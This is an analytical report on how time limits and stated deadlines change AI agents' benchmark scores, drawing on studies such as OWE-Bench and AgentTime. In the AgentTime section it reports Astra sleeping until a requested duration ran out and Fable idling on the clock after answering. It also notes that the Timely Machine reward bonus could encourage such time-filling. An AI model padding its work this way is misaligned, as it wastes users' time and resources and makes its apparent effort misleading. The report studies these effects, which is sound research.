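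Buchanan and colleagues conclude that Codex's advantage was mostly speed. Codex is still the better choice for someone who needs a repair within 15 minutes, but the scores at the original limits greatly understate what GPT-5.4 can solve in Terminus-2 given more time. The remaining 5-point gap for GPT-5.4 mini amounts to four or five tasks and could reflect a real difference between the harnesses or chance.

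Some tasks remained unsolved even at the largest time limit, where timeouts had nearly disappeared for all agents except those using the small Qwen 3.5 models. Buchanan and colleagues measured each agent's coverage, the estimated chance that at least one of several attempts solves a task. Coverage rose with the time limit for every agent, then levelled off below 100%. The plateau was lowest for agents using the smaller open models, Qwen 3.5 9B, Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B.

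In most of the remaining failures, therefore, the agent stopped on its own with a wrong result. Such a failure is much better evidence of a missing capability than a timeout is, at least for that model and harness.

The time limit also affects comparisons between models. GLM 5.1 in Claude Code reached high coverage with little time and few tokens. GPT-5.4 in Terminus-2 also reached high coverage, but needed far more tokens. GLM 5.1 would have a large lead under a short limit and a much smaller one under a long limit. The two models ran in different harnesses, so it's unclear whether GLM 5.1 was faster because of the model or the harness.

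Some of the change in pass rates between versions 2.0 and 2.1 is unrelated to time limits. Pass rates on five tasks rose from at most 15% to more than 50%, mainly because the tests had been rejecting correct solutions. One of these tasks, which involves training an image classifier, rose from 5.0% to 69.2%. Buchanan and colleagues had changed its instructions, tests, time limit, memory and number of processors together, so it is unclear how much the extra time contributed.

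### Re-scoring finished attempts at shorter limits

Testing agents with 32 times the usual limit is expensive. As with token budgets, it is cheaper to re-score finished attempts as if the limit had been shorter. Zhou and colleagues did this for nine combinations of a model and a benchmark, each with and without the three harnesses. The original limit was 9,300 seconds, or about two and a half hours. They re-scored the attempts at 17 shorter limits and counted a correct answer as a failure if it arrived after the shorter limit.

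The table shows how long the attempts took, in seconds, averaged over the nine combinations. Each row covers 6,848 attempts, including failures and timeouts.

| System | Mean | Median | Time within which 90% of attempts ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model on its own | 683 | 429 | 1,124 |
| OpenClaw | 577 | 265 | 1,635 |
| OpenCode | 531 | 217 | 1,450 |
| ZeroClaw | 513 | 259 | 1,190 |

The median attempt was much faster with a harness than without one, but the slowest attempts in OpenClaw and OpenCode took longer than the slowest without a harness. A 20-minute limit would therefore probably cut off more attempts in those two harnesses than by the model on its own. Testers can learn little from an average time about how many attempts a limit will stop.

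Of the 36 pairs of a system and a model–benchmark combination, 35 kept at least 99% of their accuracy at some limit below the original 9,300 seconds. The original limit was therefore longer than most systems needed. Much shorter limits could still reduce accuracy, because the 35 include any pair that kept its accuracy only at limits slightly below the original. The exception was Qwen3.5-27B in OpenCode on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where even the original limit may have been too short.

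Zhou and colleagues also found that the ranking of the four systems stayed the same in all eight combinations they could check. But they compared only limits at which every system kept at least 99% of its accuracy, and rankings would rarely change when scores move so little. The finding is therefore weak evidence about rankings under tight limits, where the harness gaps on Terminal-Bench appeared.

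### Why re-scoring differs from a real limit

As with token caps, re-scoring is reliable only if the agent doesn't know the limit. Suppose an agent that knows it has an hour chooses a thorough method and finishes correctly after 40 minutes. Re-scoring the attempt at 20 minutes counts it as a failure. If the tester had told the agent it had 20 minutes, it might have chosen a quicker method and succeeded after 15. Re-scoring would then understate what it could do in 20 minutes.

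Re-scoring can also give too high a score. An agent that finishes a task correctly in 15 minutes when it has an hour might skip a test or submit a half-finished program when it knows it has only 20 minutes. Only an experiment that tells agents different deadlines can show which effect is larger.

Re-scoring by finishing time also gives no credit for unfinished work. On Terminal-Bench, an agent stopped at 20 minutes may already have left files that pass the tests. To check, a tester would need to save the state of the environment at each time limit and grade each saved copy.

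### Running agents under short limits

*TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) ran agents under real time limits of 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds. Ten open models attempted four competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from data. The agent had to read the task, train a prediction model and write its predictions to a file before time ran out. Unlike on Terminal-Bench, an attempt that exceeded the limit counted as a timeout even if the agent had already written the file.

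Extra time helped, but the gains were often small and uneven. MiniMax-M2.1, the best model at predicting foot traffic in shops, reduced its error by only 2% when the limit rose from 4 minutes to 20. Each of the 10 models attempted four competitions at three time limits, giving 40 sequences of three scores. In 23 sequences the score never got worse as the limit rose, and in the other 17 it got worse at least once. If time had no effect, three scores would be in that order about one time in six, or in about 7 of the 40 sequences, so performance did tend to rise with the limit.

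The cause of the rise is less clear, because Pinchuk changed the instructions along with the time limit. At 1,200 seconds, for example, the instructions focused on XGBoost, a widely used method for making predictions from tabular data. The improvement may come from this advice as well as from the additional 10 or 16 minutes. Testing the effect of time alone would require using the same instructions at every limit.

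The reported scores also exclude failed attempts. Each score is the median of a model's first five successful attempts, and the results include only models with five successes in every competition at every limit. If a 240-second limit caused half of an agent's attempts to fail, its median could stay the same if the other half did well. Models that often fail under short limits may be missing from the results. Pinchuk reports success rates separately, and a reader needs both figures to judge the effect of a limit.

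Pinchuk's main graph of performance against time has another problem. To combine competitions with different scales, he gave the best model in each competition, at each limit, a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0:

normalised score = (model's result − worst result) / (best result − worst result)

Suppose three models score 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90 after four minutes. Their normalised scores are 0, 0.8 and 1, which average 0.6. If each model gains 0.02 by 20 minutes, the average is still 0.6. If instead the worst model falls to 0.70 and the others stay the same, the average rises to about 0.63, although performance has declined. A rising average therefore shows that more models are close to the best one, not that they perform better with more time. The count of 23 out of 40 doesn't have this problem because Pinchuk based it on the original scores.

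### Do timeouts cause low scores?

Attempts that time out often score lower than attempts that finish, but the time limit may not be the cause, because hard tasks take longer and would produce lower scores even without a limit.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 attempts at easy tasks and 500 at hard ones. The easy attempts average 40 points and the hard ones average 10, whether or not they time out, so the limit has no effect on any score. If 5 of the easy attempts and 35 of the hard ones time out, the timed-out attempts average (5 × 40 + 35 × 10) / 40, or about 13.8 points, while the other 960 average about 25.5. The gap of about 11.7 points comes entirely from the difficulty of the tasks.

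In *Agents' Last Exam*, each run could last up to five hours, and 3.8% of runs reached that limit. The rate ranged from about 1% for simpler harnesses to 5.7% for OpenClaw. If the timed-out runs scored lower than the rest, the time limit, the difficulty of the tasks or both could explain the gap.

The timeout rate limits how much timeouts could have lowered scores. Scores run from 0 to 100, so even if every timed-out run had gone from zero to a perfect score, the overall average would have risen by only 3.8 points, and OpenClaw's by 5.7. The effect could be larger on the hardest tasks if the timeouts were concentrated there.

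Further evidence suggests that time was not the main problem. Sun, Han and colleagues classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a poor approach. With more time, the agent might have corrected its approach in some of these runs, but most runs ended well before the limit because the agent treated its work as complete.

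Comparing timed-out and finished attempts at the same task would remove differences between tasks, but not all of the selection bias, because an agent that has made a mistake may run longer while it tries to repair it. The direct test is to rerun the timed-out attempts with a higher limit. On Terminal-Bench, that test showed that the limit caused much of the loss.

### Memory and processors

Hardware limits can also lower an agent's score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports a difference of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the most and least generous hardware settings. The study varied computing resources such as memory and processors and kept the Claude model, harness and tasks the same, so the difference does not measure the effect of time limits.

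Each attempt runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of a machine. At the strictest setting, the system stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount of memory, and infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of attempts. When containers could use up to three times the recommended resources, the error rate fell to 2.1%, but the score changed by no more than chance would explain. Most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway.

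Removing the resource limit lowered the error rate by another 1.6 points and raised the success rate by almost 4 points. As well as preventing crashes, the extra resources let agents use methods that need a lot of memory. In a task that involved fitting a statistical model, some agents installed several large software packages and ran out of memory before they had written any code. Others wrote the mathematics themselves and needed much less memory.

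Tight hardware limits therefore raise the same problem as tight time limits, because they favour agents that happen to choose a method that uses few resources. The effect is smaller on tasks that need fewer resources. On 227 SWE-bench problems, five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

The study's evidence on time is much weaker. Anthropic observed that pass rates vary with the time of day but did not measure the effect. The rates probably vary because servers respond more slowly when many people use them. It suggests running a benchmark at several times and on several days to average out the differences. Model developers can reserve servers for their own tests, but outside testers usually can't.

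### How Terminal-Bench 4.0 set its limits

The Terminal-Bench team used Anthropic's method to reset the limits in version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than the agents were likely to need, then chose lower settings that did not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the most advanced models rarely or never reach. At 80 tokens a second, a model could write about 2.3 million tokens in that time.

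Claude Sonnet 5 is an exception. It sometimes reached the time limit, and its running times varied widely. It used 21.6 billion tokens on the whole benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. Sonnet 5 also hit its cap on output tokens, and the team had not enabled a setting that raises the cap to 128,000. Its score may still understate what it can do, and the token cap would still apply if only the time limit were raised.

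Comparing scores from versions 3.0 and 4.0 can't show how much the new limits helped, because the team also removed 8 tasks and corrected 19. The team states that testers must run their agents again after such changes. Isolating the effect of time would require running the same agents on the version 4.0 tasks under both the old and the new limits.

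## Experiments that tell a model how much time it has

Researchers have also told agents different limits and rerun the tasks, because re-scoring finished attempts can't show how an agent would have worked if it had known about a shorter limit.

### Engineering tasks at eight time limits

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft, speeding up a database and forecasting storm surges. The normal time limits range from 4 to 18 hours. An agent can test its work on the examples supplied with the task, but the grader uses hidden cases. A score of 0% means the result is no better than the starting material, and 100% means it matches an estimate of the best attainable result. There is no pass mark, so the agent has to decide when to stop.

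Six models attempted every task at its full time limit and at seven shorter limits, each half the length of the one before. The shortest was 1/128 of the full limit, or 3 minutes 45 seconds for an eight-hour task. The instructions stated the limit, and the harness stopped any run that reached it. The grader then scored whatever the agent had produced.

The table shows the average scores (in %) at six of the eight limits. The last column gives the lowest and highest average share of the limit that each model used across all eight.

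| Model | 1/128 | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | Full | Share of limit used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.9 | 9.0 | 22.1 | 34.1 | 43.5 | 54.6 | 82–88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.1 | 14.7 | 27.6 | 32.3 | 38.6 | 44.2 | 95–106% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 14.4 | 21.4 | 31.6 | 41.6 | 60–75% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.7 | 14.7 | 26.6 | 32.1 | 37.2 | 41.2 | 95–106% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 11.8 | 74–103% |
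| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.1 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 12.4 | 56–94% |

Shares above 100% occur because the harness checks the clock only between turns.

Astra leads Fable by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to 1/8 of the full time limit. Fable ties Astra at 1/4 of the limit and leads by 10 points at the full limit. A tester who allowed one hour for an eight-hour task would therefore tend to rank Astra above Fable, the reverse of their order at the full eight hours. Opus trails Sol by 12 points at 1/8 of the limit and catches up only at the full limit.

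Each doubling of the limit adds roughly 5 points for the two GPT models. For the Claude models, the gain per doubling grows from about 2 points at the shortest limits to about 10 at the longest. Going from half the limit to the full limit raised Fable's score by 11.1 points (95% interval 7.4 to 15.2) and Opus's by 10.0 (7.3 to 12.5). Astra gained 5.6 points (2.9 to 8.4), while Sol gained only 4.0, with an interval from 0.3 to 7.6. Scores had not levelled off for any of the six models, so even those at the full limit may understate what the models can do.

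The GPT models work right up to the limit and run long jobs in the background so they can keep working. At the longer limits, the Claude models spend about half their time waiting for commands to finish. They also stop on their own, so being cut off explains little of their weakness at short limits. At 1/16 of the limit, the harness stopped 42% of Astra's runs but only 1% of Fable's and none of Opus's.

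Fable's lead at the full limit also depends on using more tokens, an average of 211 million per attempt compared with Astra's 89 million. At every token count that Astra's runs reach, Astra scores higher than Fable. Fable still costs less, at $105 per attempt compared with Astra's $235.

The choice of tasks may have exaggerated Fable 5.2's lead. Cole and colleagues rejected tasks that leading models already did well on, based on results from Astra, Sol, Opus 5.5 and the older Fable 5.1. This could lower those models' scores relative to Fable 5.2's. It can't explain why longer limits help the Claude models more, because Opus 5.5, which was used in the selection, shows the same pattern.

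### Changing only the stated limit

A shorter limit can lower an agent's score by cutting off its work or by changing how it plans. Researchers can separate the two effects in Opus 5.5 because it almost never reaches its limit.

The clearest test used the aircraft task, in which the agent designs an electric aircraft and has twelve test flights. Cole and colleagues gave Opus an eight-hour limit in 48 runs and a four-hour limit in 96 runs, with the same task, tools and effort setting. No run reached its limit, so the only difference that could affect a run was the number of hours in the instructions.

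The runs with the eight-hour limit scored 14.3 points higher than those with the four-hour limit (95% interval 8.2 to 20.7), although 38 of the 48 runs with the longer limit finished within four hours. With the four-hour limit, Opus typically stopped after about 1.1 hours.

Opus's records suggest that this happened because it spaced out the twelve test flights it was allowed according to the stated time limit, doing more work between flights when the limit was longer. It used all twelve flights in every run and usually submitted its design 15 to 20 minutes after the last one. The twelfth flight typically came 79 minutes into the run with the eight-hour limit and 51 minutes in with the four-hour limit.

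Ten of the eight-hour runs continued past four hours, and their later work may account for part of the gain but is unlikely to account for all of it. To raise the average across all 48 runs by 14.3 points, those ten would have needed to gain an average of about 69 points each (14.3 × 48 / 10) after the fourth hour.

Cole and colleagues found a smaller effect on storm-surge forecasting. They ran Opus under each limit 48 times, and the runs with an eight-hour limit scored 7.1 points higher (3.6 to 10.5) than those with a four-hour limit. The runs with the longer limit lasted 3.4 hours on average, compared with 2.3 hours for the others, and only 8 of the 48 went past four hours. Again, the harness never had to stop a run.

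Raising the aircraft limit from eight hours to sixteen added another 10.8 points (2.1 to 19.3). This time Opus worked an average of 8.9 hours instead of 2.5, so the result shows that a longer stated limit makes Opus do more work, but not that it makes the same amount of work better. Cole and colleagues did the two sets of runs three days apart, so differences other than the limit are slightly more likely to have affected this result than the storm-surge result.

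GLM-5.3 did not respond to the stated limit. On the aircraft task, it worked for an average of 1.57 hours with an eight-hour limit and 1.61 hours with a sixteen-hour limit (a ratio of 1.03, with an interval of 0.93 to 1.13). Its scores were also the same, but this is weak evidence about whether more work would have helped, because its average submission at either limit was worse than the design it was given at the start (about 0.15 compared with 0.227 on the task's original scale).

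The earlier calculation of the uncapped score fails for Opus. It would predict no gain from a longer limit, because Opus had no unfinished attempts at four hours. Re-scoring the eight-hour runs as if they had ended at four hours would also have missed most of the effect, because 38 of the 48 scores would have stayed the same. A low timeout rate therefore can't establish that a limit is long enough when the agent knows the limit.

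### One full run or two half-length runs

If a shorter limit makes an agent do less, a tester might make up for it by running the agent twice. Cole and colleagues tested this with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on five tasks. They compared one run at the full limit with two independent runs at half the limit each, submitting whichever of the two scored better on the supplied examples. They repeated each condition 48 times for each model and task, for a total of 1,440 runs.

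One full-length run scored 5.7 points higher (4.2 to 7.2) than the run chosen as the better of two half-length runs. A single half-length run scored 9.7 points lower than a full-length one, so choosing between two recovered only 4.0 points. Choosing with the hidden grades, which no user would have, still left the score 3.4 points below that of the full-length run.

The loss was 13 points on extending the amount of text a small language model can handle, 8 on aircraft design and 7 on the design of concrete buildings. The two conditions tied on arranging a program's code in memory and on filling gaps in satellite images.

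Both models did worse when the time limit was halved. Opus never ran out of time, while Sol used more than 97% of the limit in 414 of its 480 half-length runs. A tester who checked only for timeouts would have noticed the problem for Sol but missed it for Opus.

Repeated attempts did less well in this comparison than in the experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, where ten short attempts often beat one long one. Those experiments counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. In engineering work with no pass mark, a better design usually comes from improving an existing one, and the agent's own tests are an imperfect guide to which design is best. Cole and colleagues tried only two half-length runs, so the result might differ with three or more.

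More time also brought diminishing returns on some tasks. When a new run had one more hour to improve a finished building or memory design, the score rose by only half a point (−1.0 to 2.0). The new run started without the earlier run's working record, so an uninterrupted extra hour might have helped more.

### Asking an agent to work for a set time

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) added an instruction to work on the task for a full stated duration, such as 20 minutes, and to complete it as well as possible in that time. A maximum time limit, by contrast, lets the agent stop early. The study took 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, removed their original time limits and gave each agent three runs per task. The requested times usually increased by a factor of four, as in 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. Agents could continue past the requested time, but a hidden cut-off ended any run that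 lasted twice as long as the longest time requested for that task.

For each run, they measured the factor by which its duration differed from the requested time. If the request is 10 minutes, runs of 5 and 20 minutes both miss by a factor of two. The typical deviation below is the geometric mean of these factors, and a value of 1 would mean that every run took exactly the requested time.

| Agent | Typical deviation | Runs within 5% of the request | Increase in runtime when the request is 16 times longer |
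|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 2.86 | 4% | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 1.77 | 39% | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 1.18 | 63% | 12.1 times |

Fable usually ran too long on the shortest requests and stopped too early on the longest. Most of the difference between Fable and Astra comes from the models rather than their harnesses. When the researchers swapped the harnesses on 34 of the tasks, Astra still followed the requests far more closely than Fable did.

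An agent can also miss a deadline because it doesn't know how much time has passed. A language model has no internal clock, so it has to read the time from its tools or infer it from the record of its work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long their finished runs had taken. With the full record, Sol's estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other clues, the factor rose to 5.38 for Sol and to about 2.6 for Fable and Astra.

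A clock helps an agent keep to a time limit only if the agent checks it early enough. In one run, the researchers asked Fable to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question. It reasoned for ten minutes before it first checked the clock, started counting the 75 seconds from then, and answered after 15 minutes. A stated deadline of a minute or two may therefore have little effect on a model that does most of its reasoning before it uses any tool.

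### Does the extra time improve the score?

The score was the same at the longest and shortest requests on nearly two thirds of AgentTime's tasks. It rose on 23% to 25% of tasks, depending on the agent. For Astra, which ran about twelve times longer, it rose on 23% and fell on about 13%. Chance alone would produce about as many rises as falls, so the extra time probably helped on some tasks.

These results don't show that time is unimportant for hard work. Many of the benchmarks score each task as right or wrong, so a better attempt that still fails gets the same score. Others left little room for improvement. Astra, for example, correctly answered 96% of the questions from GPQA Diamond across the three requested times. Fable's unchanged scores are even weaker evidence, because it barely used the extra time on most tasks.

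A model can also run for longer without doing much useful work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the records of 49 runs in which Astra worked on agent tasks and ended on time. Near the end of 11 runs, Astra was still improving its result or running a job it needed. In 24 it was checking earlier work, which may or may not have been useful, and in 14 it appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up. Similarly, Fable had an answer to a GPQA question after about 20 seconds, then kept checking the clock until the requested 75 seconds had passed.

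Longer requested times did improve scores on some tasks. On one computer-use task, Fable stopped with a score of 36% when the requested time was 15 minutes and reached 100% when it was an hour. The agents ran each task only once at each duration, so chance may explain any single case like this.

### Why Claude models follow a limit on some tasks and not on others

The two studies seem to disagree about Claude models. In OWE-Bench, Fable 5.2 uses a nearly constant share of its limit, so its working time grows about 125-fold when the limit grows 128-fold. In AgentTime, Fable 5.1 runs only 1.9 times longer when the requested time grows 16-fold.

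The type of task explains much of the difference. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that asking for 16 times as much time made Fable run about 8.5 times longer on five benchmarks where there is always more to build or improve, such as writing a program from scratch or training a model, but only about 1.6 times longer on the other 13. In one optimisation task, Fable stopped after 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when the researchers asked for 10, 40 and 150.

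All the tasks in OWE-Bench are open-ended in this sense. Once a Claude model has answered a science question, it has little reason to continue, whatever the instruction. An aircraft could always fly better, so the stated limit gives the model a reason to stop working on it. This explanation fits both sets of results, but nobody has tested it by giving the same model a task with and without a pass mark.

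The studies also used different versions of Fable and different instructions, which may account for some of the remaining gap. An agent that stops early complies with a four-hour maximum but not with a request to work for a full four hours.

In both studies, GPT-6 Astra worked for close to the stated time, whether that time was a maximum or a request. GLM-5.3 did not pace itself even when the work was open-ended, so the effect of a stated limit has to be measured for each model.

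### Telling a model that the user is in a hurry

A user can put a model under time pressure without giving a number. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) asked six open models 2,017 questions with a normal prompt and again with an added sentence, such as one that began "I'm in a big hurry right now." The questions came from OpenbookQA (common sense), GSM8K (school mathematics) and GPQA Diamond.

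The models wrote an average of 10.6% fewer tokens on OpenbookQA, 8.4% fewer on GSM8K and 5.5% fewer on GPQA. Accuracy on OpenbookQA and GSM8K changed by less than one percentage point for every model. The table gives the results for GPQA, the hardest set.

| Model | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, urgent | Tokens, normal | Tokens, urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.1% | 28.3% | 2,900 | 2,851 |
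| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.9% | 34.3% | 598 | 551 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.0% | 49.3% | 808 | 754 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 48.2% | 52.1% | 695 | 635 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 33.8% | 38.0% | 5,106 | 5,065 |
| QwQ 32B | 59.5% | 62.4% | 6,847 | 6,332 |

Every model was slightly more accurate with the urgent prompt. Wang and colleagues suggest that urgency may make a model reason more directly, with fewer chances for error. The table gives only weak support for this. The DeepSeek model gained the most, 4.2 points, but its answers were less than 1% shorter, so shorter reasoning can hardly explain its gain. GPQA Diamond also has only 198 questions, so 4.2 points is equivalent to about eight questions.

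These urgent prompts reduced the models' work much less than a low reasoning-effort setting or a short limit on an engineering task can. Accuracy held when token use fell by 5% to 11%, but it might not hold if token use fell by half. The models are also small or old compared with those in OWE-Bench, and they answered in one go without tools.

### Training a model to use its time

*Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models with a timer could adapt to a shorter deadline. The researchers measured how long each model usually took, then allowed it 75% of that time and counted late answers as wrong. On the mathematics competition AIME, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each answered only a third of the problems on time.

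Some models rarely used the timer. GPT-5.1 used it on 8% of GPQA questions. But using it wasn't enough, since Qwen3-8B did so on 94% of the questions and finished only 36% on time. To meet a deadline, a model also has to estimate how much work remains and change its plan.

Ma and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model, TimelyLM-8B, in two stages. It first learned from worked examples that met their time limits, most of them written by much larger models. It then practised under different limits, with this reward for a response that took time t under a limit T:

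- A late response earns 0.
- A wrong response on time earns a small fixed reward.
- A correct response on time earns the fixed reward, a reward for accuracy and a bonus proportional to sin(π/2 × t/T).

The bonus grows with the share of the limit that the model uses. It reaches 71% of its maximum at half the limit and 99% at 90% of the limit, so the model gains little by using the last 10%.

The next table compares TimelyLM-8B with the ordinary Qwen3-8B at 75% of the usual time. Accuracy counts late answers as wrong, and the last column divides accuracy by the share of questions answered on time.

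| Test | Model | On time | Accuracy | Accuracy among answers on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Qwen3-8B | 30.0% | 26.7% | 89% |
| AIME | TimelyLM-8B | 53.3% | 33.3% | 62% |
| GPQA Diamond | Qwen3-8B | 36.0% | 20.0% | 56% |
| GPQA Diamond | TimelyLM-8B | 52.0% | 36.0% | 69% |
| MATH | Qwen3-8B | 48.0% | 42.0% | 88% |
| MATH | TimelyLM-8B | 56.0% | 52.0% | 93% |

On AIME, TimelyLM-8B answered many more problems on time, but its accuracy rose by only 6.6 points, so most of the additional answers were wrong. Its larger gain on GPQA may reflect better scientific reasoning as well as better timing, because it was trained on a million examples written by a 235-billion-parameter model. A comparison with a model trained on the same examples without time limits would separate the effect of better reasoning from that of better timing.

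The bonus for using more time gives a higher reward to the slower of two correct answers, even if the extra time added nothing. Training with it could therefore teach a model to fill the time, as Astra did when it slept. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra's training included such a reward.

A model's size also affects how well it does under a deadline. Ma and colleagues had Qwen3 models of several sizes play text-based adventure games under time limits. When the game responded instantly, the 8-billion-parameter model beat the 32-billion-parameter one in *Detective* at limits of 50 to 120 seconds, because it could make more moves. When each response took about 50 seconds, the models made similar numbers of moves and the largest model did best in all four games. Models could therefore rank differently in a test with a fast simulated tool than in a workplace with slow tools.

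### Planning around a deadline or feeling pressure

The experiments by Wang and colleagues show only that the wording of a request changes what the models write. The researchers call the shorter answers to urgent users "temporal empathy", which suggests something like a human response to another person's stress, but a model may write less after "I'm in a hurry" because such requests usually come before short replies in its training text.

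Wang and colleagues also built a game in which an agent has to cross a grid to reach a bomb before it explodes, and every token of reasoning uses up time. Two of the four models, Llama 3.3 70B and QwQ 32B, wrote less per move as the time ran down. They didn't do this in a version with no time limit and treasure instead of a bomb, so the countdown probably caused the change. But shortening the reasoning is also the best way to win, and a simple program that divided the remaining time among the remaining moves would do the same.

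The behavior recorded in OWE-Bench likewise looks more like planning than panic. On four of the five tasks in the comparison of full and half-length runs, Opus 5.5 read its deadline in the first or second step and stopped once it had too little time for another change and a full check. With about 23 minutes left in one run, it wrote that "there's not enough time for another change plus a full validation run".

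A shorter deadline might make a model do worse work in the same amount of time, as stress sometimes does to people. To check for this, Cole and colleagues compared the final results of half-length runs with the state of full-length runs at their halfway point, on the building and memory tasks. The half-length runs scored 0.010 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from 0.040 lower to 0.020 higher, so there is no sign here that the shorter deadline made the agents careless or more focused. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data, and it covers only two tasks and two models, so a stress-like effect could still appear elsewhere.

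An agent might also hurry as its context window fills, since a nearly full window can mean that the run is about to end. Opus's response to stated deadlines makes this plausible but isn't evidence for it, because those experiments varied the hours available, not the room left for text. The effect would be hard to isolate because a long record can itself make a model less accurate. A test could give two groups of agents the same task and the same long record, then tell one group that it has far less room left. If that group stopped earlier or skipped more checks, the stated limit would be the cause, since both groups had the same amount of text.

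## Comparisons with human test takers

When researchers compare people with AI systems, they often give both the same number of hours. This can favour either side, because people and models use the time differently.

### Eight hours on RE-Bench

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested human experts and AI agents on seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning engineering, such as speeding up a training script or repairing a damaged language model. The 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. When both had two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the agents scored slightly lower than the experts, and with 32 hours they scored half as high as the experts.

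The experts' attempts lasted eight hours each, so 32 hours of human work means four attempts, of which only the best counts. The agents' hours also went into several runs. The comparison at 32 hours therefore shows which side gains more from repeated attempts, but it doesn't show which would do better on a single four-day project.

A short time limit can make a model look better compared with people, because people start slowly. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) watched 50 recordings of people working on tasks for METR. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. Across all the recordings, they spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they had once known.

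Suppose a person spends an hour reading and then gains 10 points an hour, while a model gains 20 points in its first half hour and 2 points an hour after that. After two hours the model leads 23 points to 10. Their scores are equal after about 3.6 hours, and after eight hours the person leads 70 to 35. A tester who allows only two hours will conclude that the model is better at the task.

The fourfold lead at two hours probably also understates what the experts could do in that time. All the human attempts lasted eight hours, so at the two-hour mark the experts presumably expected to have six more. With a two-hour limit, they might have skipped the slow groundwork and looked for a quick gain. Re-scoring an agent's long run at a shorter limit has the same problem.

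Models improved quickly on these tasks after 2024. Kwa and colleagues turned RE-Bench into a pass-or-fail test, in which a run passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the newer version) passed 11% of the time, o1 7%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 4%, o4-mini 27% and o3 40%. If human scores are spread evenly around their average, about half of the experts would fail too, so o3 was close to matching a typical expert's eight hours of work. The human scores may be somewhat high because these experts could use AI tools.

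METR now includes RE-Bench in a larger set of tasks and combines newer models' results into a single figure, the time horizon.

### Contests held under human rules

In the heuristic division of AtCoder's yearly programming final in Tokyo, contestants spend many hours improving a solution to one open-ended problem. The 2025 final lasted ten hours and included an OpenAI model, which heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) describes as specially adapted. The model led for most of the contest but finished second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) reports that Dębiak's final score was about 9.5% higher than the model's.

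As in RE-Bench, the model led early in the 2025 final, but a person was ahead at the end. If the contest had lasted five hours, the model would probably have won.

In 2026, extra time was no longer enough for the human contestants to win. The heuristic final ran over two days, and the organisers chose a problem meant to suit people, but OpenAI's agent won by a wide margin. Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score. In the algorithm division, where contestants look for efficient exact solutions, the agent solved all five problems in seven hours, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. The 2025 and 2026 finals used different problems, so the results don't show exactly how much the AI systems improved.

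The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for people under 20, gives students 4.5 hours for each of its two exams. In 2025, Google DeepMind earned a gold medal with 35 out of 42 points. The IMO's president confirmed the score, according to Google, as reported by Dawn (2025). Google said its system solved the problems within the official time, according to The Express Tribune, whereas earlier AI attempts had relied on lengthy computation. OpenAI also claimed 35 points, but Gizmodo reports that the IMO could not verify this score because OpenAI worked on the published problems without entering the contest.

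The organisers had more control in 2026. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that companies had to submit their answers within a time limit and received the problems only after the students had sat the exam. One entrant, Xiaohongshu, said that the rules prohibited human help and that the organisers graded the answers.

| Contest | Time limit | AI result | Who graded it |
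|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025, Google DeepMind | 4.5 hours per exam | 35 of 42 points | IMO graders |
| IMO 2025, OpenAI | 4.5 hours per exam | 35 of 42 points | OpenAI's own claim |
| IMO 2026, several companies | a set limit, after the students' exam | full marks, by the companies' account | IMO organisers, according to Xiaohongshu |
| AtCoder heuristic final 2025 | 10 hours | second | AtCoder |
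| AtCoder heuristic final 2026 | two days, no submissions overnight | first | AtCoder |
| AtCoder algorithm final 2026 | 7 hours | five of five problems | AtCoder |

The time limits alone don't show how much computation the AI systems used. Sakana AI reported that its agent used $1,300 of computation when it came first in another AtCoder contest, ahead of 804 people working at the same time. The agent combined several companies' models. At $144 an hour, the rate Kwa and colleagues derive from a Google engineer's salary, the same money would pay for about nine hours of human work.

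### What equal clock time does not equalise

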